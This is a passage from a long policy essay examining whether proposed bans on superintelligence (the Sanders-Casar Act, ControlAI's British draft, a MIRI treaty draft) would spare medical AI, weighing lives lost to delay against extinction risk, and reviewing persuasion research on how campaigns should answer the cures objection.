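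A court wouldn't have to accept a press release as a description of what a model can do. It might also decide that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, which would exclude a model that only writes code for human researchers. But the alternative test, greatly accelerating the process, is much easier to meet, and most people would call a doubling a great acceleration. Reason is probably right about the leading models. The same case would be harder to make against older and smaller ones, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

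Biologists in César de la Fuente's antibiotics laboratory write programs with ChatGPT. The skill that lets an assistant write software for them also lets it write software for AI researchers, so a ban aimed at AI researchers' use could deprive the laboratory of this help. Because the ban includes the word "possess", a university research group that had downloaded a free model with one of the six traits would be breaking the law by keeping it. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

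The sponsors' proposed federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might keep a model legal by removing its ability to hack. This would work best for abilities that medicine doesn't need. It would be much harder to remove a model's ability to do AI research without damaging the programming skills that biologists rely on.

After the Act's pause on advanced AI ended, companies would still have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. According to Tom's Guide, this applies to models that meet certain technical requirements, so simple hospital software should not be covered. Drug companies would get the next general model only after Congress had created an agency and that agency had written its rules and approved the model.

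By November, Casar was also talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. Such a bill could affect almost no medical AI, because hardly any medical system designs its own successor. But when an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing Act, which Reason notes never defines recursive self-improvement. If the shorter bill borrowed the Act's trait about accelerating AI research, it could still cover the chatbots that medical researchers use.

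### Human approval in the British bill

ControlAI's draft is more precise than the American sponsors' accounts of their bill. It divides precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants". The home secretary would have to list computing power as a precursor resource, but the draft sets no numerical limit. The largest suppliers would record who uses their computers, how much and, where known, why. A university that trained a large biology model would therefore appear in a register, but would not need permission.

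The precursor skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A system counts as having such a skill only if it can use it "independently", without meaningful human direction. AlphaFold does not meet this condition because it needs a scientist to supply a sequence. The drug-design program that proposed VX probably wouldn't either, since people had to change its goal and would have had to make the molecules. This condition makes the British draft much less restrictive for narrow medical tools than a ban on anything that gives uplift.

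A ban would be more likely to catch an agent that runs a chemistry laboratory by itself. If the agent could independently design and order dangerous compounds, its developers would have to take precautions against making it materially better at this, including filtering the training data and managing related skills that might carry over. A drug company wants its agent to get better at designing molecules that affect the human body, and much of that skill also applies to designing poisons.

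Developers who deliberately improved one of the listed skills would commit the same offence as people trying to build superintelligence, and could be imprisoned for life. The drafters evidently expected someone to claim that a dangerous system was for curing cancer, so the draft does not excuse work because it was "intended to produce benefits of any kind" or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". Many medical researchers would want to use that defence.

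The draft does not exempt medicine or research, but two provisions would help researchers. Before making rules about precursor skills, the home secretary would have to explain to parliament why the rules would not restrict more than the danger requires, and review that explanation at least every six months. The burden on each developer would also have to be proportionate to the risk. But the home secretary could issue an emergency order, for up to six months at a time, against someone who had broken no rule.

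The draft is strictest on automated AI research, which it names as an accelerant and makes a crime. An AI system may not act with "material autonomy" in doing a substantial part of the work of designing or training other AI systems. A system has this autonomy if it influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

A ban could affect laboratories that have no interest in building superintelligence. For example, an agent might test a batch of proteins, use the results to retrain the model that predicts which proteins will work, and then choose the next batch. Although choosing proteins is biology, retraining the model is AI research. The laboratory would probably comply with the ban if a scientist fixed the retraining method in advance, but the people running the agent could be committing a crime if it redesigned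 the model on its own.

The draft therefore addresses Gwern's argument about speed by legally requiring a wait for human approval. The wait would be most disruptive to work done entirely on a computer, such as an agent testing hundreds of designs for a protein model overnight.

### AlphaFold as a precursor

ControlAI uses the word "precursor" much more broadly outside the bill. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay on the group's website, Leahy and Alfour define precursors as all the tools, technologies, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing superintelligence. They say many of these are useful for science, and their first example is "AlphaFold and its follow ups".

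They give the example to defend AlphaFold. They argue that the United States should not ban precursors unilaterally, because it would give up scientific and economic benefits while China continued. But they also recommend international agreements that would prohibit superintelligence and "regulate and monitor" its precursors. Together, the two passages imply that governments should regulate and monitor AlphaFold.

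They don't explain how AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, is critical to building superintelligence. They may have grouped it with every powerful AI system now in circulation. The British draft, which a court would apply, is narrower and would not treat AlphaFold as having a precursor skill.

Still, an opponent could quote the essay beside the campaign statement in which ControlAI praises specialised AI for advancing science and medicine. The two are compatible, since governments praise medicines and also regulate them. But a campaigner who had told an audience that the ban would spare AlphaFold would have to explain why her own organisation lists it as a step towards superintelligence.

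### Computation limits and large biology models

A limit on computation is easier to apply than a definition of intelligence, because officials can count chips and hours, but it applies regardless of what a model is for. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI, Malo Bourgon's institute, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. It would also cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ operations, and companies use such training to adapt general models to biology.

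Training figures for well-known models, from their developers or from the research group Epoch AI, show where these limits fall.

| Model | Use | Training computation (operations) | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein shapes | About 3 × 10²¹ | Below the reporting level |
| AlphaFold 3 | Proteins with DNA, RNA and drugs | About 4 × 10²² | Reported and monitored |
| ESM3 | Designing proteins | About 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Just over the limit |
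| Evo 2 | Reading and writing DNA | About 2 × 10²⁴ | Twice the limit |
| GPT-4 | General language model | About 2 × 10²⁵ | About twenty times the limit |

These estimates put AlphaFold 2 at about one seven-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, a much larger share than Aguirre gave but still far below every proposed limit. AlphaFold 2 is the campaigners' favourite example, but it is unusually small. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, and Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, are also specialised in biology, and the proposal from MIRI's researchers would have stopped both unless it had made an exception.

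Their draft does let the international agency enforcing the treaty exempt activities in fields such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and allow exempt projects to exceed the limit under supervision. So the proposal with the strictest limits is also the one that explicitly allows exceptions for medicine. This fits Bourgon's admission that stopping the race would mean losing some benefits, since people who expect their rule to block useful work have a reason to write an exception.

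Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ is a thousand times higher, and Evo 2 used only about one five-hundredth of it, so biology models could grow much larger before reaching it. The cap would mainly affect the largest general models.

Governments have sometimes been stricter with biology models than with others. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because officials were worried about pathogens. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a law based on the same concern would subject genome models to inspection at a much smaller size than chatbots.

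### Five systems under six rules

The table shows how each proposal would apply to five kinds of system. The entries for the Act are based on its sponsors' summaries and press accounts, and the entries for Sobel's bill are based on ControlAI's draft.

| Proposal | Software that flags urgent scans | AlphaFold-type model | Very large biology model | General chatbot used to find antibiotics | Agent that automates research on protein models |
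|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Statement | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted unless superintelligent |
| Aguirre | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted below 10²⁷ operations | Permitted below the cap if people direct it | Doubtful, depending on how general it is |
| ControlAI's essay | Probably not a precursor | Precursor | Precursor | Precursor | Precursor |
| Sanders-Casar Act | Permitted | Probably permitted | At risk if it could help design weapons | Leading models at risk, new ones paused | Forbidden on a plain reading |
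| Sobel's bill | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, perhaps with filtered data | Permitted, with precautions for new versions | Forbidden without human approval of each stage |
| MIRI draft | Permitted | Permitted, larger ones monitored | Forbidden above 10²⁴ unless exempt | No new leading models | Probably forbidden |

No proposal would ban software that flags urgent scans, because it has no precursor traits and usually needs little computation. Most authorised AI devices are for radiology, so campaigners can honestly reassure most hospitals. The exception would be a product that depends on a large general model. A hospital would keep its current version, but the supplier might have to wait for a better one.

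AlphaFold-type models are nearly as safe from a ban. Their developers would face some monitoring under the MIRI draft, and the models would escape the Act only if regulators interpreted "uplift" sensibly. A regulator who treated every program that could help with a toxin as a weapons risk would ban much of computational biology, but I expect scientists and drug companies would prevent that.

The large biology models are harder to judge. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, partly so that nobody could easily use the model to design one. The British draft would require similar filtering of training data, and Evo 2 suggests that such a rule need not stop the research. The American sponsors, however, cite AI-designed viruses as evidence of danger, and those viruses came from earlier work with the same family of models. A biologist's model could have a forbidden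 trait because it is good at designing viruses that attack drug-resistant bacteria.

Under the British draft, a laboratory could keep using its current chatbot, but a new version would be a problem if it was materially better at independent hacking. General models tend to improve at hacking as they improve at programming, so the law might not ban medical chatbots but could well hold them at about their present ability. That would preserve most of what de la Fuente's laboratory uses now and block the more capable models on which Dario Amodei's forecast depends.

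The agent is the kind of system most of these proposals are designed to stop. Its purpose makes no difference under either bill, because the protein models it improves are still AI models. Campaigners could defend this by pointing out that an agent able to redesign a protein model could probably learn to redesign itself. They would then have to accept that the ban would block one promising way of speeding up medical research.

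### Where the promise and the legal text part

The Future of Life Institute's promise is almost entirely consistent with its Statement, partly because the Statement is one sentence that nobody has to enforce. A government that turned the Statement into law would have to decide when a company had begun to develop superintelligence. It would probably do so with a list of precursors like those in the two bills, and the institute's assurance about tools would then depend on that list.

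Sobel's promise to parliament about science and medicine holds under his bill for scanners and protein predictors, but not for autonomous research agents. The clause about "benefits of any kind" shows that the drafters considered beneficial projects and decided not to protect them. A more accurate promise would be that medical AI may continue as long as people direct it. This is less attractive than a promise to spare medicine, but it is easier to defend, and most patients would probably approve.

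Neither the releases from Sanders and Casar nor the press accounts of their bill mention an exemption for medicine. But on a call with reporters on 23 September, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. The bill would indeed leave much of AI alone, though a researcher can't tell from his assurance whether it would spare her own model, and the bill's list of traits gives her reason to doubt that it would.

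An explicit exemption, like the one MIRI's researchers wrote, would bring the law closer to the promise, but someone would have to decide what counts as medical. Companies would have an incentive to describe general models as medical ones, and OpenAI already sells a general reasoning model adapted for drug discovery. Evo 2 would be a hard early case, because an official would have to decide whether a program that can write the DNA of a virus is medical technology.

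## What a delay would cost in lives

Opponents of a ban can agree with Anthony Aguirre that scientists with good tools would eventually cure cancer without superintelligence. He admits that cures "will take longer", and opponents can point out that people will die in the meantime.

Suppose human researchers, working as they do now, would cure cancer in 2200. If by 2035 companies could build AI that does everything a medical researcher does, and hundreds of millions of copies joined the tens of thousands of leading researchers at work today, the cure might come by 2040. Some people who accept this reasoning still want AI to slow down, because humanity could recover from a delay but not from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

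Sceptics point out that trials, manufacturing and distribution took up most of the time with the COVID vaccines. Optimists answer that AI might learn to verify a drug without testing it on people, so that regulators would relax their rules or patients would buy the drug in a country that allowed it. They add that a hundred million extra planners could have worked out how to use every factory and lorry during the pandemic, and could have trained new workers. The argument about planning is more convincing than the one about trials, because nobody yet knows how to prove a drug safe for people without testing it on them.

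Slow trials do not by themselves reduce the number of lives lost to a ban, though. If testing and manufacturing add ten years, patients get the cure in 2050 without a ban and in 2055 with a five-year ban, so they still wait five years longer. Trials reduce the loss only if hospitals can run a limited number of them and chemists with permitted tools can already supply enough good drugs to fill them, because a superintelligence would then have little to add.

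### Counting the lives

A rough formula for the cost of a ban is:

cost in lives = years of delay × share of annual deaths averted × annual deaths

About 62 million people died in 2024, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which uses United Nations figures. Our World in Data gives 63 million for 2025. If, as an illustration, superintelligence would prevent 20% of deaths each year, slightly more than a cure for every cancer would, a five-year delay would result in 62 million deaths that it would have prevented (5 × 0.2 × 62 million).

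The formula also holds if the cures arrive gradually. If new medicines took fifteen years to reach their full effect, a ban would delay every stage by five years, and the total extra deaths would still equal the number the medicines would prevent in five years at full effect.

The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), so lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. If a five-year ban led to 62 million deaths, it would have to lower that chance by about 0.76 of a point to save as many people as it killed. Lowering the chance from 10% to 9% would be enough, but lowering it to 9.5% would not.

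A promise to spare medical tools adds one term to the formula, the share of the benefit that permitted tools would still secure. If that share were half, the ban would lead to 31 million deaths, about as many as cancer causes in three years, and would need to lower the chance of extinction by only 0.38 of a percentage point to offset them. If it were nine tenths, the ban would still lead to about six million deaths.

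Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% and safety research reduces it by only a hundredth of its value each year. A five-year ban would lower the chance to about 9.5%, saving some 40 million lives in expectation. That is fewer than the 62 million lives the ban would lose if it stopped medical progress, but more than the 31 million it would lose if the promise were kept and AI tools for medicine continued.

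However, the promise to spare medicine changes whether a ban is worthwhile for surprisingly few people. If safety research reduced the risk by a tenth of its value each year, the ban would save over 300 million lives on average and would be worth it even without any medical tools. Dean Ball put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, so he could expect a perfect ban to save at most 820,000 lives, and tools would have to secure almost 99% of the benefit for him to break even. On these assumptions, the promise should only sway someone who thinks a ban would lower the risk by between 0.38 and 0.76 percentage points. But hardly anyone forms an opinion this way, and someone who has never estimated the risk may find the promise much more important than it is in this calculation.

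The half is also a guess about law, since tools would secure less under the stricter proposals.

### How the answer moves with the assumptions

| Assumption | Lives lost if tools secure nothing | Lives lost if tools secure half | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 5% of deaths averted | 15.5 million | 7.8 million | 0.19, or 0.09 with tools |
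| 5 years, 20% | 62 million | 31 million | 0.76, or 0.38 with tools |
| 5 years, all deaths | 310 million | 155 million | 3.8, or 1.9 with tools |
| 20 years, 20% | 248 million | 124 million | 3.0, or 1.5 with tools |
| 40 years, 20% | 496 million | 248 million | 6.0, or 3.0 with tools |

The 20-year delay in the table is the one Max Tegmark said he would accept to build superintelligence safely. Forty years is roughly the delay a permanent ban would cause, based on Dario Amodei's forecast. The table keeps annual deaths at 62 million, which understates the deaths from longer delays because populations are ageing. The United Nations projects about 123 million deaths in 2100. If annual deaths rose steadily towards that figure, a forty-year delay would lead to more than 600 million deaths.

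But AI tools might deliver all the same cures late instead of delivering only half of them. If laboratories using tools found every cure two years after a superintelligence would have, about 25 million people would die whom earlier cures would have saved, even if the ban lasted forever. Campaigners for a permanent ban therefore need a stronger claim than campaigners for a short one, namely that tools would eventually find the same cures.

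Counting years of life instead of lives helps the campaigners. Most people who die are old, and a cure might give them ten more years on average, so the 62 million lives would represent 620 million years. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, so the ban would break even at 0.19 of a percentage point instead of 0.76. But superintelligence might also reverse ageing, in which case the ten years could become hundreds and the campaigners would lose this advantage.

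The formula also assumes that superintelligence would turn out well. Malo Bourgon puts the chance of a terrible outcome somewhere between 25% and 75%. Nobody would get the cures in that case, so the 62 million lives would fall to about 46 million at a 25% chance and about 16 million at 75%.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned a wide audience about the dangers, has made the most detailed argument about delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the popular comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares humanity to a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Some 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a world without superintelligence isn't safe for them either.

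His simplest calculation considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years on average.

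Medical tools barely affect this result. If they doubled the remaining 40 years of life to 80, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%. Tools matter far more if the benefits of superintelligence are modest. If it would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the acceptable risk is 33%, and tools that provided ten of those years would cut it to 17%. A campaigner's promise about tools is therefore a good answer to somebody who hopes for a cancer drug, but not to somebody who hopes to live for centuries.

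Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research is making the launch less dangerous. Each further year of research lowers the risk, but some people die before the launch. In his basic model, waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance of disaster falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Starting from a 20% chance of disaster, the best wait is about eight months.

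Most of that impatience comes from Bostrom's assumption that people die at a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. He spreads the risk of death evenly over the 40 years an average person has left, although most people face little risk for decades and then a great deal. The actual rate is 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year, or 0.77%, according to *All countries*, a table from INED, the French demographic institute. With that rate, his formula gives a threshold of about 6%, and the wait grows from eight months to about eleven years. It would be nearer ten if the calculation allowed for the rising death rate of people now alive as they age. Bostrom advises readers not to focus on exact numbers, but this correction turns a short pause into a long one.

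He argues that new treatments arriving before superintelligence would let more people survive the wait, so society could wait longer. If ageing were about to slow by 90%, he writes, people might sensibly postpone the launch for 50 years. He doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would have such an effect quickly, because their drugs would still have to pass trials and reach patients around the world. A superintelligence's drugs might face the same delay.

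He advises moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He expects researchers to learn far more about safety in the first months with the real system than in years of preparation. A ban on development would come too early to benefit from this. Campaigners would answer that a company with a finished system and competitors close behind is unlikely to pause at all.

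### Whether future people count

Bostrom's 2026 calculation deliberately leaves out everyone who has not been born. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that almost all the people who will ever live may be in the future, because civilisation could spread to other stars and last for billions of years. For someone who wants the largest possible number of good lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of more than 10 million years. Lowering it by even a millionth of a point would justify a five-year ban, whether or not tools secure half of the cures.

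The same essay reaches a different conclusion for people whose obligations are mainly to the living. They must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age, which gives them a reason to want progress sooner. The two works are therefore consistent, though the second reads very differently on its own. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls its support for acceleration "abhorrent". He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

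Readers made similar objections in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, compared the paper's viewpoint to that of a sociopath willing to kill anyone in his path. He said that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the view as a whole, but that governments in practice spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations.

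To test how much concern for the future it takes to change the result, another reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. The eight-month wait became 11 years, and these people could still expect to live about a thousand years. Launching at once was no longer the best choice in any case in Bostrom's basic table.

Another commenter pointed out a problem with comparing lives and probabilities at all. The paper treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second choice monstrous, but it would at least leave survivors who could have children. Equating 62 million lives with 0.76 of a percentage point of risk has the same flaw. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should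 accept a ban for a smaller reduction in risk.

Even people who reject extreme gambles may accept moderate ones. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, and warned that selfish people should be willing to gamble more.

### A ban without an end date

The formula gives very different death tolls for a five-year ban and a forty-year ban, but nobody can know in advance which one the Statement's conditions for lifting its prohibition would produce. If a ban intended to last five years had a 10% chance of lasting forty, the expected delay would be 8.5 years and the expected loss about 105 million lives, or 53 million if tools secured half the benefit.

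Bostrom gives three reasons why a ban might become permanent. He argues that a political campaign that stigmatises superintelligence is more likely to produce a permanent ban than a technical decision by officials is. A strictly enforced international ban would also leave no country where development could continue and put pressure on the others. Finally, he suggests that the people in charge might always be those with time to wait. Someone who is neither old nor sick can reasonably prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group of healthy people will be in charge.

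The Statement's condition of strong public support makes this problem worse, because the people who would gain most from an early end to the ban are always a minority. Fewer than 1% of the population die in any year. A reader of Bostrom's paper answered that any realistic pause would end when the world agreed either that superintelligence was safe or that the risk was worth taking. A conditional ban should work that way, but the world might never agree.

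### Who dies during the wait

Aguirre replies that people can wait until superintelligence is safe and "almost everyone" will still benefit. This is accurate for a short wait. In five years about 310 million people would die of all causes, which is less than 4% of the present population. Deaths would equal about 15% of the present population over 20 years and about 30% over 40 years, although some of the dead would be people born during the wait. An eighty-year-old would probably not survive a 20-year wait, and a patient with a year to live would not live to benefit even under the shortest ban in the table.

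The reply therefore works for humanity as a whole but not for some individuals. A campaigner can say that humanity will get the benefits later, but she can't honestly promise them to a man with advanced cancer unless the permitted tools might save him. The promise to spare medicine matters most to patients like him, who also have the least time to wait for those tools to pass through trials.

Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay. He rejects the idea that life after seventy adds little, citing a study by Tsevat and colleagues in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is a reason not to discount old people's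 deaths too heavily when counting years of life.

His claim about the poor is weaker. According to INED, life expectancy is about 64 in Africa and 80 in Northern America, so Africans have fewer years to wait. But only 3.8% of Africans are 65 or over, compared with 19% of Northern Americans, and cures for cancer or dementia would mainly help the old. About 4.7 million children under five died in 2023, many of them from diseases that doctors can already prevent or treat. Their families usually lack money or a nearby clinic, and neither a superintelligence nor a protein model would necessarily change that.

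Several readers of Bostrom's paper worried that a few billionaires might keep the 1,400 years of life for themselves. Europe and Northern America account for roughly 12 million deaths a year. If new treatments never spread beyond those two regions, the formula would give about 12 million lives lost to a five-year delay instead of 62 million.

Concern for relatives also complicates the division between old and young. A grandmother may prefer a longer wait because her grandchildren have more to lose in a catastrophe, while her daughter may prefer a shorter one because she wants her mother to live. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

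Some readers proposed cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it worked, patients could wait through a ban of any length. Bostrom thinks present methods may already be good enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He sees more promise in medicine that slows ageing, which he says AI short of superintelligence might help develop faster. Campaigners promise something similar, but he draws the opposite conclusion about timing. He argues that if better AI will soon help people live long enough to wait, any pause should come as late as possible.

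## How audiences respond when a campaign promises to spare medicine

Most people will hear the argument that a ban would delay cures in a headline or a short video, and will react to those few sentences. Campaigners have to decide whether to mention cures in them at all. Communication researchers have tested this kind of choice since the 1940s, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

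Suppose a town council wants residents to support a bus lane, but shopkeepers fear losing customers. A leaflet that covers only the faster buses is one-sided. A leaflet that also mentions the shopkeepers' fear is two-sided, even if it doesn't respond to it. If the leaflet adds that sales rose on a street with a similar lane, it includes a rebuttal, which seems to matter more than mentioning the fear.

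In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments that compared one-sided messages, which present only the case for a position, with two-sided messages, which also mention an opposing argument. On subjects other than consumer advertising, two-sided messages that rebutted the opposing argument were more persuasive and seemed more credible than one-sided ones. Two-sided messages that left the argument unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided ones and seemed no more credible. The audience's education and initial opinion made little difference, so a campaign may not need separate texts for sceptics and supporters.

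In *Testing a model of message sidedness*, Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) had already found the same ordering in an experiment with 17 messages. Using many messages was sensible because an experiment with a single leaflet can't separate the effect of the rebuttal from the effect of that leaflet's wording.

The differences are small, though. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the 1999 data along with data on 29 other choices that persuaders face. They measured each difference as a correlation, r, where zero means two versions of a message work equally well. If opinion is split about evenly, an r of 0.05 means roughly five more people in every hundred end up on the favourable side with one version than with the other.

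Across 107 studies and 20,111 people, the average difference between two-sided and one-sided messages was −0.002, presumably because the gains from rebutting opposing arguments and the losses from merely mentioning them cancelled out. The loss from mentioning an argument without answering it was statistically significant, but it can't have been much more than seven people in a hundred, because the lowest average O'Keefe and Hoeken found for any message choice under any conditions was −0.071.

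Results also varied widely between experiments. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true result of a similar new study would probably fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. A campaigner who picks the form that works better on average could easily do worse with it. Allen and colleagues found more consistent effects, but their 17 messages were probably more alike than those in 107 separate studies.

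These figures measure how much more one message persuades than another, not how much either persuades on its own. If a one-sided and a two-sided leaflet each persuade half the town, the difference between them is zero even though both are persuasive.

Including more evidence was one of the few choices that reliably made messages more effective. Over 31 studies, messages with more evidence did better than messages with less by an average of 0.225, and the prediction interval, from 0.040 to 0.395, was entirely positive. A campaigner will therefore probably do better by explaining why medicine can manage without superintelligence than by just asserting it. Opponents may gain less than they expect from showing a dying patient. Messages about an identifiable victim did better than messages about unidentified ones by only 0.052 on average, though some of those studies were about giving money, which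 is a different decision from supporting a law.

### Which campaign texts answer the cures objection

Few of the campaigners' public texts both raise the objection and answer it.

| Text | Does it raise an objection? | Does it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's summary | No | No |
| The Statement on Superintelligence | No, but it says AI tools may bring health | No |
| Hardin's press release | Only by denying that AI development would slow | Yes, but with hardly any reasons |
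| Tegmark's Lisbon talk | Yes, that nobody can separate good AI from bad | Yes, by comparison with vaccines and cloning |
| Aguirre's chapter | Yes, that cures would take longer | Yes, at length, while conceding the delay |
| Bourgon's interview | Yes, that a ban might cost humanity its cures | Partly, because he accepts some loss |

The Statement, the best-known text, does not fit O'Keefe's categories well. Its opening paragraph describes the benefits of AI tools but does not mention that a ban might delay cures. For readers who had never thought of that objection, the Statement is a one-sided message with a friendly opening, so it should not lose persuasiveness by leaving the objection unanswered. Readers who already worry about cures will notice the subject and find no answer, which is closer to the kind of message that did worse. The research therefore supports no firm prediction about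 how audiences respond to the Statement.

Hardin answers the objection in the press release, but mostly with assertions. Johnnie Moore, for example, gives no reason for calling superintelligence unnecessary. Another signatory, the actor Stephen Fry, argued that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. That is a reason to fear superintelligence, but it does not show that a cancer researcher could do without it.

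Malo Bourgon's frankness about lost benefits may not make him more persuasive. Messages that concede a drawback without answering it tend to persuade least. People who listen to the whole podcast hear both the concession and his reasons for accepting the loss, but people who see only a thirty-second clip of the concession miss the reasons.

### Warning people before the attack comes

Campaigners can also prepare an audience for an argument it has not heard yet. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in the 1960s that people could build resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine builds resistance to disease. A campaigner using this method, called inoculation, would tell voters that companies will claim the ban would end cancer research, and explain why it would not, before the companies' advertisements appear.

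Researchers who pooled several dozen inoculation experiments in 2010 found a moderate effect. Inoculated people resisted a later attack by about 0.43 of a standard deviation more than people who had received no message, so the average inoculated person resisted better than about two thirds of those people. This effect is larger than the one O'Keefe found for rebuttals, but the comparison favors inoculation because he compared two persuasive messages, while the 2010 researchers compared a message with none.

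They found that protection was about equally strong whether the attacker used the argument people had heard rebutted or a different one. A voter who had heard why the ban would not stop cancer research might therefore also resist the claim that nobody can define superintelligence. But the protection faded after two weeks, and a bill takes months or years to pass, so a campaign would have to repeat the warning.

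The promise to spare medicine does not inoculate audiences by itself, because it doesn't warn them of an attack. Because the promise is predictable, opponents could also inoculate people against it. A lobbyist might tell a congressional aide that campaigners will soon promise to protect medical AI, and that she should ask them whether a general-purpose model used to design antibiotics counts as medical AI. When the aide hears the promise, she will treat it as the evasion she expected. This is a version of the exposure claim in which the opponent speaks first.

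When people hear both sides, their response also depends on how convincing each argument is. In experiments published in 2007 by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, participants read about a proposal to limit a city's growth, together with one or more arguments whose strength the researchers had measured beforehand. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the limit, and the economic cost was a strong one against it. Either could move opinion alone, but they roughly cancelled out when people heard both. A weak argument did little even when repeated, and it could push people further towards the other side when a strong argument opposed it.

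If "AI tools may bring health" is a weak argument and "your doctor won't get the next model" is a strong one, the campaign might do better not to mention medicine. If campaigners can give a strong reason why AI tools are enough, the two arguments should roughly cancel, leaving opinion about where it began. That would be a reasonable outcome for a campaign whose main argument is the danger of extinction. Before applying these results to AI, researchers would have to ask people how convincing they find each argument, because experts are poor judges of which arguments will convince the public.

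### What Americans told the institute's pollsters

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of a poll that the Future of Life Institute had ready for the launch of the Statement. The poll surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The sample was weighted to match the population, and the margin of error was plus or minus 2.2 points.

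Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and is close to what others call AGI. Later they read a description of "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks and nearly matches the Statement's definition of superintelligence. Both descriptions mentioned that advocates promise benefits and critics warn of risks, which made them fairer than the wording of many campaign polls.

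Curing diseases was the most popular reason to build expert-level AI, with 83% calling it a good reason and 8% a bad one. The closest benefit for superhuman AI was "ending disease, aging, and death", which 58% called a good reason and 22% a bad one. Part of that drop probably comes from the wording, because someone who wants a cure for cancer may not want an end to death. More people, 67%, called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason, and that goal is unlikely to disturb anyone.

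Even so, 57% of respondents thought that expert-level AI should never be developed, or only after developers had shown it to be safe and controllable, and 64% thought the same of superhuman AI. Since 83% saw cures as a good reason to build expert-level AI, at least 40% of American adults must think this and still not want it built yet. The same arithmetic gives at least 22% for superhuman AI. These people either have an answer to the cures objection or don't find it decisive.

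The firm also tested how much respondents knew about what current AI can do. Among the quarter with the highest scores, 91% called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 68% of those with the lowest scores. But the high scorers were also the most cautious, with 72% opposed to building superhuman AI now or ever, compared with 49% of the low scorers. Learning more about AI may make people appreciate both its medical benefits and its dangers, but the high scorers were also older and better educated, which might explain the pattern.

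This suggests that the cures objection is less powerful with the American public than its supporters assume, but it does not show that promising to spare medicine helps. Like Max Tegmark's audience in Lisbon, respondents judged benefits and risks separately, without having to weigh cures against safety. The firm also gave everybody the same descriptions, so nobody can compare people who had heard a promise about medicine with people who had not.

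Respondents most often named social media and traditional news as their sources of information on AI, so they are much more likely to see the line about health on its own than to read Anthony Aguirre's chapter explaining it. One in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety and would be hard to reassure with a promise from anyone.

### From 5% in favour to 95% against

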